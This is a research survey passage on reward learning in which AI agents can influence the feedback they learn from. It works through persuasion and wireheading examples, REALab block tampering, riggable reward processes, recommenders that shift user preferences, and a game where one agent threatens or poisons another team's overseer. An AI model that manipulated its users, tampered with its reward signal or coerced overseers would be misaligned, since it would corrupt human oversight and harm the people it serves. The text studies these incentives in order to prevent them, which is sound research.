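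One option, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested for data that consist of the user's actions, is to assume that the user is "Boltzmann rational". This means that he might choose any action, but the probability that he chooses it grows exponentially with how well it serves his goals. The assumption may describe a user who is left to himself reasonably well, but it needn't describe one whom the agent has deceived or frightened. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that such a likelihood does not model data the agent has tampered with.

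The likelihood takes the agent's action as an input, so designers could in principle specify how people respond to each kind of pressure. But this would require something like a complete theory of manipulation, and common practice is far from it. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *REALab* that many common likelihoods do not depend on the current state of the world, although tampering works by changing that state. They also warn that if the likelihood is inaccurate, an agent may exploit any difference between the reward it infers and the true one.

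In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) considered the problem for systems that act only by producing text. They worried that such a system could manipulate a person into giving it more positive feedback, since language can be an effective way to influence people's judgement. They thought the known remedies for feedback tampering were hard to apply. Some need full Bayesian or counterfactual reasoning, and some limit the user's ability to correct a bad reward function.

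A poor likelihood can do damage even if nobody manipulates anyone. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes out of blocks. If the person wants shape A, the next block has to go at the side. If he wants shape B, the next two blocks go at the side and on top, in either order. The robot's likelihood assumes that the person acts as if he were working alone, so that someone who wants B picks one of the two places at random. A block at the side is then twice as likely to come from someone who wants A. If the robot's initial probability for A is $b$, seeing a block at the side raises it to

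$$\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

Suppose $b$ is 0.25. The new probability of A is 0.4, so the robot still assigns B the higher probability and puts a block on top, which completes shape B. If the person had put his own block on top, the robot would have added one at the side to complete B. Whenever the initial probability of A is below one third, the person cannot prevent the robot from building the wrong shape.

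This robot treats even the strongest hint the person can give as weak evidence, but it isn't trying to influence him. Lazarski and Fisac propose a likelihood in which the person chooses his moves partly to inform the robot. Someone who wanted B could have made that clear by putting a block on top, so a block at the side now indicates A. This is still an assumption about how people behave, and earlier critics feared that a robot relying on it would do badly with people who weren't trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fisac reply that the assumption makes the robot more responsive to what people do, whether or not it is accurate.

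### A user whom the agent can persuade

An invented example shows how a direct learning agent can come to manipulate its user even though his preferences are a fixed node. The user wants either rocks or diamonds, with probability 0.5 each, and the agent can gather only one kind. Rocks are worth 2 to him if he wants them, diamonds are worth 1 if he wants them, and whichever he doesn't want is worth nothing. The agent can ask him which he wants before it gathers anything. The designers believe his answers are right 90% of the time and build this into the likelihood.

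If the user says "rocks", the agent believes with probability 0.9 that he wants them, and it expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from gathering rocks. If he says "diamonds", it expects 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from gathering diamonds. It expects to hear each answer half the time, so the value of asking is

$$0.5 \times 1.8 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 1.35.$$

If it doesn't ask, the best it can do is to gather rocks, for an expected 0.5 × 2 = 1.

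Now suppose the agent can also give the user a sales talk about rocks before he answers. Afterwards he says "rocks" 90% of the time, whatever he really wants. The agent has given many such talks and predicts his answers correctly. But the designers' likelihood doesn't take sales talks into account, so the agent continues to treat every answer as 90% accurate. It therefore values persuasion at

$$0.9 \times 1.8 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 1.71,$$

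which is better than 1.35, and it gives the talk. In fact, the answer of a persuaded user reveals nothing about what he wants. Whatever he says, he wants rocks with probability 0.5, so the true value of the agent's plan is

$$0.9 \times (0.5 \times 2) + 0.1 \times (0.5 \times 1) = 0.95.$$

The agent would have served him better by gathering rocks without speaking to him at all.

An agent whose likelihood includes the effect of the talk has no such reason to persuade the user. After the talk, it would still assign probability 0.5 to the user wanting rocks, so it would gather rocks whatever he said and expect a value of 1. It asks instead of giving the talk, because asking has an expected value of 1.35.

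Both agents face the same user and have the same fixed node in their diagrams, but Claim 4 does not apply to the agent that persuades, because that agent violates Assumption 3′. It can't observe the true reward, so it ranks its plans by the reward it expects to infer from the user's answer. The quantity it maximises therefore depends on the data. This does no harm if the agent uses the same probabilities to predict the answer and to interpret it, because the inferred reward then equals the true reward on average. If the probabilities differ, the agent can increase the inferred reward by influencing the answer. Before the talk, it believes with probability 0.5 that the user wants rocks, but it expects this probability to average 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 after the talk. A consistent Bayesian would expect the average to stay at 0.5.

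The paper's pseudo-code for direct learning avoids the problem by using a single model for both prediction and interpretation. But the paper also suggests that, in practice, designers might build such an agent as a standard reinforcement learner that applies its current update rule to predicted future data. It correctly notes that this agent has nothing to gain by tampering with the update rule later, but fixing the rule does not protect the data that go into it.

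The two sets of probabilities may well diverge. The agent can learn to predict what users say after a sales talk because it observes their answers, but it never observes what they really want, so it keeps its designers' interpretation of those answers. An inexperienced agent that expected persuaded users to answer like anyone else would value persuasion at 1.35, the same as asking, and would have no reason to prefer it. In this example, the incentive arises only once the agent predicts people well. A finding of no incentive holds however capable the agent is if it depends only on a missing path, but it can fail as the agent improves if it also depends on the likelihood.

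Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, developed a way to detect this kind of mismatch. They studied wireheading, in which an agent alters its own reward sensor so that it always shows the maximum. Their agent uses one probability distribution to predict the reward signal and another to interpret it as evidence about an unknown utility function. They prove that if the agent can choose any action, it ranks its actions exactly as a plain reward maximiser would, so it has just as much reason to tamper. If it may choose only actions after which the two distributions agree on the probability of every possible reward, its average future belief about the utility function equals its present one, and the incentive to tamper disappears.

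The sales talk would fail this test because the agent predicts that a persuaded user will say "rocks" 90% of the time, whereas the prior and the designers' likelihood together imply 50%. The designers don't have to tell the agent what persuasion is or list the forms it could take. This is the method's main attraction, since they are unlikely to think of every form in advance.

But the test compares only how often each answer occurs. Suppose a different talk confused the user so badly that he answered at random. He would still say "rocks" half the time, so the talk would pass. The agent would treat his answers as 90% accurate and expect 1.35, but the true value would be 0.75. It would have no incentive either to confuse him or to avoid confusing him. The test also requires the designers' likelihood to be right about honest answers, because otherwise even asking the user would fail it. Everitt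 and Hutter leave open how to specify the interpretation so that it matches the agent's predictions whenever nobody has tampered with the signal.

The fixed node can itself help the agent to improve its likelihood. Suppose the agent has given the talk to many users, chosen at random, half of whom want rocks. If the talk can't change what they want, half of them still want diamonds afterwards, and yet 90% say "rocks". Even if everyone who wants rocks says so, 80% of those who want diamonds must be saying "rocks" as well. On this reading, which is the most favourable to persuasion, the talk is worth

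$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 1 = 1.1,$$

which is still less than asking. An agent could therefore discover from the answers alone that the talk is a bad idea, without ever learning what any particular user wants. The argument does require that the talk leaves preferences unchanged. If it really made people want rocks, all of those answers might be sincere.

### REALab and feedback that the agent can influence

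Kumar and colleagues assume that an agent will be able to influence any feedback mechanism, because both are parts of the same world. Their running example is an automated personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If the assistant gets the user hooked on addictive games, his preferences may become easier to predict and satisfy, and he would then give higher ratings.

In their formal model, the world is in state $S_t$, the agent submits a query $K_t$, and a feedback function $\delta$ returns the true feedback. What the agent receives has also passed through a corruption function $c$, which depends on the next state of the world:

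$$D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t), \qquad \tilde{D}_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1}).$$

For the personal assistant, the true reward represents the user's idealised preferences before any manipulation. So the model has a fixed node for what the user wants, but everything between that node and the agent is open to influence. The corruption function plays much the same role as a likelihood, since both relate true feedback to what the agent observes. But a Bayesian designer usually commits to one likelihood, while Kumar and colleagues want learning algorithms that work for a class of corruption functions.

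REALab is a simulated three-dimensional world for testing such algorithms. Ordinary simulations deliver the reward through a channel the agent can't tamper with, but in REALab the feedback is carried by physical objects in the simulated world. For example, a reward can be represented by how far apart two blocks are along one axis, and the agent can change it by pushing or picking up a block.

In one task, an agent can collect small apples worth 1 each or a large apple behind a locked door, which is worth 10 but ends the episode. It can also move blocks, which changes the observed reward far more than any apple does. A standard reinforcement learning agent ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them away. An agent that learned to imitate demonstrated actions collected apples and left the blocks alone, though it did somewhat worse than its demonstrator. A third agent chose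 the action an adviser would rate highest at each step. It mostly collected apples, but when going for an apple brought it right next to a block, it picked up the block.

These results suggest that the type of feedback and the way an agent uses it strongly affect tampering. The three designs did not include direct learning, and Kumar and colleagues hoped that later work would test approaches such as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. They describe REALab as a valid but incomplete test, so failing it is a serious warning but passing it proves much less. An agent can do the apple tasks without noticing the blocks, and when the blocks were too far away, it never discovered that it could tamper with them. Because a personal assistant's job is to deal with the person who rates it, it is unlikely to overlook that person.

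Even if agents can in principle influence any feedback, in some settings they are unlikely to. Kumar and colleagues accept that careful design can sometimes secure the feedback, for instance by physically separating a robot from the machines that calculate its reward. An agent that learns only from data collected before it acts also has little or no opportunity to tamper, although Kumar and colleagues expect real systems to alternate between collecting data and learning from it. When people give the feedback, Kenton and colleagues suggest that one person could talk to the system and another evaluate it. This would make direct persuasion harder, but the evaluator would still have to look at what the system wrote.

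In 2020, Kumar and colleagues cited mixed evidence on how much algorithms influence people. Recommendations could significantly change how much people said they enjoyed films and jokes, but most large studies of recommendation algorithms and political polarisation had found fairly mild effects, with some showing an increase and others a decrease. Kumar and colleagues expected systems to have more opportunities to influence people as they became better at understanding their surroundings. If they are right, designers who rely on direct learning will have to keep revising the likelihood as their agents find new ways to affect what people say.

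## Overseers whose preferences the agent can change

Direct learning, in which an agent uses its user's feedback as evidence about what he originally wanted, works only if he originally wanted something. But a child choosing a career may adopt whatever goal the first parent he asks suggests. An adult may start with clear preferences, only for the assistant trying to satisfy them to change them. In both cases the learner's actions help determine what it ends up pursuing, so there is no fixed preference for it to learn about unless its designers choose one.

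### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. The agent's actions, and the observation it makes after each one, form a history $h$. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to every complete history. A reward-learning process $\rho$ assigns a probability to each reward function given a complete history, written $P(R \mid h, \rho)$. This definition doesn't require any of the reward functions to be the correct one.

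In the running example, a child asks his mother or his father whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the answer becomes his goal. The banker goal is easier to satisfy, so it yields a reward of 10, while the doctor goal yields 1. Whether the child is learning anything depends on what he expects his parents to say.

A process is unriggable if the agent's choice of policy $\pi$ makes no difference to the average reward function it can expect to end up with. If $\xi$ is the agent's prior over possible environments, then

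$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R$$

must be the same for every $\pi$, and the same must hold from any later point in the history. Otherwise the process is riggable. If the child knows that his mother will say "banker" and his father "doctor", the process is riggable, because he chooses his goal by choosing whom to ask. The agent that gave its user a sales talk about rocks also had a riggable process, since it expected the talk to strengthen its belief that he wanted rocks.

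A process is uninfluenceable if some rule $\eta$ assigns reward functions to environments, and the history matters only as evidence about which environment $\mu$ the agent is in:

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi).$$

The environment $\mu$ determines how the world, including the parents, would respond to anything the agent did. The agent can learn these facts but can't change them, so $\mu$ is a fixed node, and the reward function depends on it instead of on the agent's policy. The child's process is uninfluenceable if he knows that his parents agree but not which career they favour. He can then find out which world he is in by asking either parent.

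Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, for the same reason that a consistent Bayesian can't expect to shift his own beliefs in a chosen direction, but some unriggable processes are influenceable. Suppose each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The child has an even chance of becoming a banker whichever parent he asks, so the process is unriggable. But in a world where his mother would say "banker" and his father "doctor", his choice of whom to ask determines which goal he becomes certain of. No fact about that world could make both conclusions correct, so the process is influenceable.

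Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. With a large enough set of environments, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same optimal behaviour. But the counterpart can be strange. For the child whose parents answer independently, it can use the reward function $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ when both would say "banker", where $R_B$ and $R_D$ are the banker and doctor goals. This function penalizes success as a doctor, although neither parent said it should. The equivalence is about averages, so it doesn't show that an unriggable process tracks anything a person wants.

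An agent can also exploit an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides. With or without the swap, it has an even chance of getting the reward function for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap, because it then earns reward when its opponent wins, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

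### The cost of steering what one learns

An agent with a riggable process may even give up reward to steer it. Suppose the child knows that his mother will say "banker" and his father "doctor", and that asking his mother reduces his reward by 1 whichever goal he adopts. He can get 10 − 1 = 9 by asking her or 1 by asking his father, so he asks her. Yet measured by either goal alone, asking his father would have been better, scoring 10 instead of 9 on the banker goal and 1 instead of 0 on the doctor goal. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never takes such a sure loss, and that for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions produces one.

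They also trained agents on a small grid version of the example. An agent could go north for money, worth 10 to a banker, or south for a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. The father was one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east, and each move cost 0.1. An agent that had asked neither parent gave the two goals equal weight.

In one test, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent could learn this over repeated runs. It learned to go straight for the money without asking. It calculated its reward as 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, but by the standard both parents would have given it, it scored −0.1. Fetching the stethoscope would have scored 0.9. In another test, the parents' answers were independent, and the agent asked its father because he was closer. It expected an average of 5.2 but scored 2.45 by the mother's standard, while an agent that asked the mother scored 5.0.

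In the second comparison, the experimenters stipulate that the mother is right. They could instead have given each parent's opinion half the weight, which would also make the reward function depend only on facts outside the agent's control. So uninfluenceability stops the agent from choosing its own goal, but the designers still have to choose the rule that determines that goal. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that designers would have to work out a great deal in advance, because a process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. This is a serious drawback, since the ability to correct a mistaken reward function is one of the main reasons for involving an overseer.

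### When the person changes

The parents in this example have answers ready before anyone asks. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider a person whose preferences change as he deals with the agent. Their model extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent's actions move it between states that yield reward. They add a variable $\theta_t$ for the person's "cognitive state", meaning whatever affects how he evaluates the agent's behaviour, such as his preferences, beliefs and mood. The world and the person change together with probabilities

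$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world and $a_t$ is the agent's action. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$. They call the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. Unlike the model of direct learning, it has no intended parameter that stays the same throughout.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that a "true" reward function exists behind these changing ones, and they think designers couldn't find it in practice even if it did. Designers would need either a correct model of every bias and change of mind or a person who gave perfectly unbiased feedback. Adding $\theta_t$ to the state of the world doesn't help either, because designers still have to decide how much each version of the person counts.

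In one example, an agent can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. An unconverted Bob values this at −100 per step, and a converted Bob values it at +100. Showing him a theory converts him for the next step, and leaving him alone turns him back. If we suppose that being left alone is worth 0 to the unconverted Bob, then three steps give these totals:

| Whose preferences judge the agent | Shows theories at every step | Leaves Bob alone |
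|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob's at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | 300 | 0 |

An agent that maximises either of the last two totals converts him. The agent judged by his preferences at each step needs three steps to make this worthwhile, but the agent judged by his final preferences would convert him even with only one step.

Carroll and colleagues argue that familiar systems come close to these objectives. A recommender trained on clicks gets its reward according to the user's preferences at the time of each click. A chatbot trained on ratings of its finished answers gets its reward from a rater who has already read them, so it may gain by flattering him or sounding authoritative. These comparisons are idealised, since a real rater usually changes much less while reading one answer than Bob does.

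Most readers will side with the unconverted Bob, but the same numbers would also fit a man who hates running until a coach gets him out of the door, and who stops enjoying it if he stays at home. In that case, many people would side with the version of him who runs. As Carroll and colleagues point out, the structure of the problem may therefore be insufficient to show which influence is desirable.

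### Judging by the original preferences

The agent judged by Bob's original preferences leaves him alone only because he started out unconverted. If he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the agent would show him theories forever and convert him again whenever he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They imagine a therapy chatbot trained on a client's present judgements. If the client approved of his unhealthy habits of thought during training, the chatbot would encourage them, even if he would later have come to question them. Retraining may not help, because if the chatbot has kept him from changing, he will approve of the same things again.

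An agent that judges outcomes by a person's original preferences can also end up changing the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An agent that serves his original ambition persuades him to become a poet and keeps him in that life, although each further step is worth −10 by his new preferences.

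A causal diagram can correctly show no control incentive in such cases. The reward for showing Bob theories depends on his original opinions and the agent's actions, not on his later opinions, so keeping him converted is a side effect. Carroll and colleagues define an incentive to influence more broadly. Under their definition, the incentive exists whenever every optimal policy makes the person's cognitive states develop differently than if the agent had done nothing. This includes side effects, so an objective can pass the path test for the person's later preferences and still create an incentive to influence the person.

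The path test can give a different answer if those later preferences affect the world. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. If she can also shop for herself, her later preferences partly determine what she eats. An assistant that maximises the satisfaction of her original preferences then gains by keeping her worried about her health. It has a control incentive on her later preferences even though its reward function doesn't include them.

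### Other ways to count preferences

The following table describes the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

| Objective | What judges each step | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person's original preferences | Can hold him to them, or make him miserable in pursuing them |
| Real-time reward | His preferences at that step | Rewards making him easier to please |
| Final reward | His preferences at the end | Ignores every earlier objection to being changed |
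| Natural shifts reward | The preferences he would have had by then without the agent | Gives up on improving them, and may still change him |
| Constrained real-time reward | His preferences at that step, which must develop as they would have without the agent | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | His present preferences, looking one step ahead | Makes the agent less capable, and some influence pays at once |
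| Privileged reward | One reward function that the designers consider correct | They have to choose it, and serving it may still change him |
| ParetoUD | Every reward function he could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

Shortening the agent's horizon can remove its incentive to convert Bob, since his conversion takes time to raise the reward. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of models where a person can change once and never change back, an agent with the real-time objective will change him if this raises his long-run average reward and the agent's horizon is long enough. But a short horizon also encourages clickbait, which attracts clicks today and loses users' trust later. A recommender with a longer horizon would have reason to avoid it. The right horizon therefore depends on the kind of influence, and one system may be capable of several kinds.

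ParetoUD allows the agent to influence a person only if the result is "unambiguously desirable", meaning that the agent's policy scores at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass this test, the agent chooses one that no other can beat under some of these reward functions without scoring worse under others. This could permit a tutor to change a pupil in ways that all of the pupil's possible selves would welcome, but in Bob's case only inaction passes.

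The objective is cautious, but it gives a veto to every version of a person that the agent could produce. If a more persuasive agent could turn the pupil into someone who despised learning, that possible self might veto the lessons even if the agent never meant to produce him. Becoming more persuasive can therefore reduce what the agent is allowed to do. The designers also have to define what counts as doing nothing, which is far from obvious when someone has just asked a chatbot for advice.

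Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a very cautious agent or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. Their toy examples show that each objective can fail, but not that it will fail often. They note that people help one another without a theory of how to weigh past and future selves, and they hope that AI assistants could reach similarly acceptable compromises.

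### Should old preferences judge new ones?

The best argument for keeping preferences fixed is that judging harm requires a stable standard. If the conversion is judged by Bob's new opinions, the agent can remove his objection by converting him thoroughly enough. The conversion is still a loss of 300 under his original preferences. Bob may not be able to report the problem himself, because he may not know what happened. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found shifts in moral judgement that lasted 14 days and suggests that users may be unaware of such influence.

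*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support their users' agency, applies a fixed standard of this kind. In effect, its scoring treats the user's values as fixed and his beliefs as open to correction. An assistant loses five points for pressing a user to abandon a value he has stated, three for subtler steering, such as unsolicited counterarguments, and seven for saying nothing about a user's factual error.

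People's values often depend on their beliefs, so correcting a false belief may change a person's values. A man who opposes a vaccine because he thinks it contains poison may reasonably change his mind when he learns that it doesn't. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, the instructions for classifying conversations exclude from "value judgment distortion" any change that follows naturally from correcting a factual misunderstanding. They also exclude cases where the assistant helps a user articulate values he already held. This rule is sensible but hard to apply to an assistant that misleads people by telling the truth selectively.

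The main objection to treating preferences as fixed is that people also change their minds for legitimate reasons. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that an AI system can do wrong by preventing a legitimate change of values as well as by causing an illegitimate one. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that preferences shift with age, circumstances, past choices and how a question is worded. They add that schools deliberately cultivate fairness and tolerance, and that public health campaigns try to change what smokers want. Some of these changes would count as harm if judged by the pupils' or smokers' original preferences.

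These arguments show that a person's original preferences are a poor target for an agent to maximise, but they are weaker objections to using those preferences as a warning. If a person ends up much worse off by his old standards, something has happened to him that needs a justification, which a good teacher or therapist could often provide.

*static vs dynamic alignment* argues for an AI that follows what a person wants now rather than what they wanted when it was trained. Such an AI would let Alice change her mind about fast food. But an assistant that plans ahead also needs a way to weigh what she will want next week. If it measures her future satisfaction by her future standards, it again has a reason to change those standards.

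Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, discusses the same choice for AI advisers that help people live by their own values. An adviser can "drop anchor" at the values its user started with or "chase the horizon" by following the user's current values. Lang notes that people are allowed to revise their wills, divorce and withdraw consent, which makes little sense unless their values can really change. But a lapse of willpower can look much like a change of values. Lang therefore wants the adviser to reason with the user about which it is, and to accept a radical change only if the reason for it is equally strong. For example, the adviser might ask a vegetarian who starts requesting steak recipes what changed his mind.

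This gives the user a say when it matters, but the conversation is also a way to influence him. An adviser that challenges every change it dislikes and accepts every change it likes could steer him without overruling him. The adviser might also lose points on *HumanAgencyBench* for offering unsolicited counterarguments. Kanwal and Tran face a similar difficulty. They want designers to govern how preferences develop so that, among other things, the person endorses the changes on reflection. But a converted Bob might reflect carefully and still endorse his conversion.

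Formal work has made more progress on preferences that change for reasons unrelated to the agent. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies a person and an assistant who interact over many rounds. In each round, the person knows his current preference and acts, and the assistant sees only that action before responding. Both then receive the same reward. The paper's learning algorithms guarantee at least about 63% of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would earn, minus a per-round shortfall that shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

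The person's preference can differ from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before the first round. Each round therefore has its own fixed node, and the assistant can't gain by changing what the person will want next. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove fundamental limits on learning to assist when an adversary chooses each preference based on earlier rounds. A person whose preferences the assistant influences need not behave like an adversary, so those limits may not apply, but neither does the guarantee for preferences fixed in advance.

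## Manipulating one person's feedback to change what another AI learns

An agent with no reason to influence its own overseer may still gain by influencing someone else's. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) describes this problem in a setting with several pairs, each made up of a person and an AI assistant that learns what the person wants from their feedback. What an assistant learns determines what it does, which may affect the other pairs. An assistant can therefore have a reason to manipulate a person it doesn't work for, so that the person's own assistant learns the wrong goal or learns nothing.

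Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had already listed ways for one agent to corrupt what another learns, such as changing its reward function or training labels, or hiding evidence from it. In one example, someone attacks a rating system by discouraging the least satisfied customers from leaving reviews. Ward and colleagues use multi-agent influence diagrams to ask when an agent would gain from this kind of interference.

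### The path through another person's feedback

Call the two teams M, for manipulator, and T, for target. Each has an overseer and an agent. Ward (2021), in *Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, a set of slides, gives two paths that make manipulation possible:

$$\text{M's agent} \to \text{T's overseer} \to \text{T's agent} \to \text{M's reward}$$

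$$\text{M's agent} \to \text{T's reward}$$

On the first path, M's agent influences what T's overseer says, which influences what T's agent does, which affects M's reward. The second path gives M's agent something to threaten or bribe T's overseer with.

Now suppose an analyst draws the feedback from T's overseer as a fixed source of information. The feedback depends on the overseer's preferences and informs T's agent, but no arrow leads to it from M's agent. This removes the first link in the first path. M's reward still depends on what T's agent does, but M's agent cannot change that through the feedback, so the analyst finds no incentive to manipulate T's overseer.

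T's designers could easily make this mistake, because they may leave team M out of their causal diagram. They would draw their own overseer and agent, check whether their agent could gain by tampering with the overseer's feedback, and perhaps correctly conclude that it couldn't. But this check doesn't cover anyone else's agent. Manheim observes that models often omit opponents by treating their behaviour as noise.

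Antos and Pfeffer (2012), in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, give a test for when an analyst can safely replace a person's decision with a chance node. They look for four patterns in the graph that could give him a reason to prefer one action to another: he might affect his own utility directly, manipulate another player, signal something he knows, or control what another player finds out. If none of these applies, they replace his decision with a uniformly random choice. T's overseer fails this test because he knows what he wants and gains by signalling it to his agent. Someone who passed would have no reason to give one answer over another, so his answers would be useless as feedback.

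People may also misreport their preferences without pressure from an AI system. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study a system that learns from several people, each of whom may try to steer it towards their own preferences. They show that with existing algorithms, a single strategic rater can make the result arbitrarily bad for the group. However, any algorithm that gives $k$ raters no reason to misreport performs, in the worst case, $k$ times worse than the best policy.

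### The vaccine game

Ward and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical pandemic in which two teams make two types of vaccine. The overseer of team $j$ gives type one a weight $\theta_j$ between 0 and 1, and his team's reward is

$$R_j = \theta_j N_1 + (1 - \theta_j) N_2,$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of each type that the agents make. Each overseer knows his own weight, but his agent has to infer it. The overseers say which type they prefer, and then the agents make either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each. M's agent can commit to a threat to destroy all the vaccines.

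As a numerical example of the threat, suppose each agent makes its own batch and both batches count towards both teams' rewards. M's overseer gives type one a weight of 0.8, and T's overseer gives it 0.2. Each agent initially considers every weight equally likely. If its overseer names a type, the agent makes 90 of that type. If the overseer says nothing, the agent makes 50 of each, because it expects that mix to be worth 50, while 90 of one type would be worth only 45 on average.

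| What T's overseer does | M's reward | T's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks truthfully, with no threat | 90 | 90 |
| Gives in and says nothing | 122 | 68 |
| Defies the threat, and M's agent carries it out | 0 | 0 |

M's team gains 32 if T's overseer stays silent, because T's agent then makes 50 of each type instead of 90 of type two. After receiving the threat, T's overseer can get 68 by giving in or nothing by speaking up, so his best response is to give no true feedback. If an analyst draws his feedback as fixed, only the first row of the table remains.

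M's team would also lose everything if its agent carried out the threat, so the threat works only if T's overseer believes that the agent is committed to it. Ward and colleagues assume that the agent can commit. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that such commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human can't intervene, which gives people a reason to delegate them to AI agents. M's own overseer would want to call off the destruction, so the threat depends on him being unable to stop it.

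In an informal summary of the paper, Ward (2022) changes the example so that M's agent poisons T's overseer, who then gives no feedback. This requires no commitment, and the victim has no choice to make. In both versions, it is correct to draw the preferences of T's overseer as a fixed node, since neither threats nor poison change which vaccine he prefers. It would be a mistake to draw his feedback as fixed too.

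Ward defines a manipulation incentive as an incentive to influence another player's action in a way that lowers that player's utility, where the formal definition of influence compares equilibria of the game. T's loss of 22 meets the utility condition. In the discussion of the summary, one commenter objected that almost anything said to a group will leave someone in it worse off, so the definition would count nearly all communication with groups as manipulation. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't affect the vaccine game, because a threat to destroy everyone's vaccines is coercive under any sensible definition.

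### The shared value prior

Ward and colleagues propose that agents start from the assumption that all the overseers want similar things, which they call the shared value prior. In the vaccine game, this means

$$|\theta_M - \theta_T| < \varepsilon$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. They state that $\varepsilon \le 1/18$ is small enough to make manipulation a bad choice for M's agent.

The bound comes from comparing the two kinds of batch. A batch of 50 of each type is worth 50 to any team, and a batch of 90 of type one is worth $90\theta$. The mixed batch is therefore better whenever

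$$\theta < \frac{5}{9} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{18}.$$

By the same reasoning, the mixed batch beats 90 of type two whenever $\theta$ is above 4/9. Suppose M's overseer says he prefers type one and T's overseer says he prefers type two. Then $\theta_M$ is above 1/2 and $\theta_T$ is below 1/2. Since the two weights differ by less than 1/18, $\theta_M$ must be below 5/9, so M's agent should make the mixed batch. It couldn't have learned this from its own overseer alone, because the answer "type one" is consistent with any weight from 1/2 to 1. If M's agent had silenced T's overseer, it would have made 90 of type one by mistake.

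Ward and colleagues conclude that an agent will manipulate someone's action only if doing so is more valuable to the agent than observing what the action would have been otherwise. Under the prior, another person's feedback is evidence about what the agent's own overseer wants, which makes observing it more valuable.

With the two-batch numbers, the prior does deter the threat, but mostly for a different reason. Suppose only M's agent uses the prior, and M's overseer has said "type one". Without the prior, the agent would expect T's overseer to name either type with equal probability, so T's batch would be worth 45 to M on average. Silencing T's overseer would raise this to 50. With the prior, the agent expects T's overseer to say "type one" as well, so T's batch is worth about 67.5 to M, and silencing him would lose about 17.5.

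The information is worth much less than that. If $\theta_T$ is equally likely to be anywhere within 1/18 of $\theta_M$, the overseers disagree in only about one game in 36, and learning of a disagreement improves M's batch by at most 5. M's agent leaves T's overseer alone mainly because that overseer is likely to ask for what M's team wants anyway.

The prior is less effective against a threat that forces T's overseer to say "type one". The threat changes T's batch only when the overseers disagree, so M's agent risks little by making it. If the weights are 0.51 and 0.49, M's team gets 94.1 by listening and 91.8 by making the threat. With weights of 0.54 and 0.49, it gets 91.4 by listening and 97.2 by making the threat. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that influence may be worth more than observation even with the prior. They also warn that the prior could lead an agent to interrogate the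 other overseer for as much information as possible, much as a direct learning agent might interrogate its own.

The overseers may also want quite different things. Ward and colleagues consider the prior realistic in open-ended settings and argue that designers have a selfish reason to adopt it, since it gives their agents more information. But that reason holds only if the prior is true. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, an agent that uses the prior hears the overseers disagree, wrongly infers that both are nearly indifferent, and makes the mixed batch. If only M's agent does this, M's team gets 68 and T's gets 122. If both agents do it, each team gets 100, compared with 90 from honest feedback without the prior. A false prior can help everyone if all the agents share it, but each designer would do better by giving it up.

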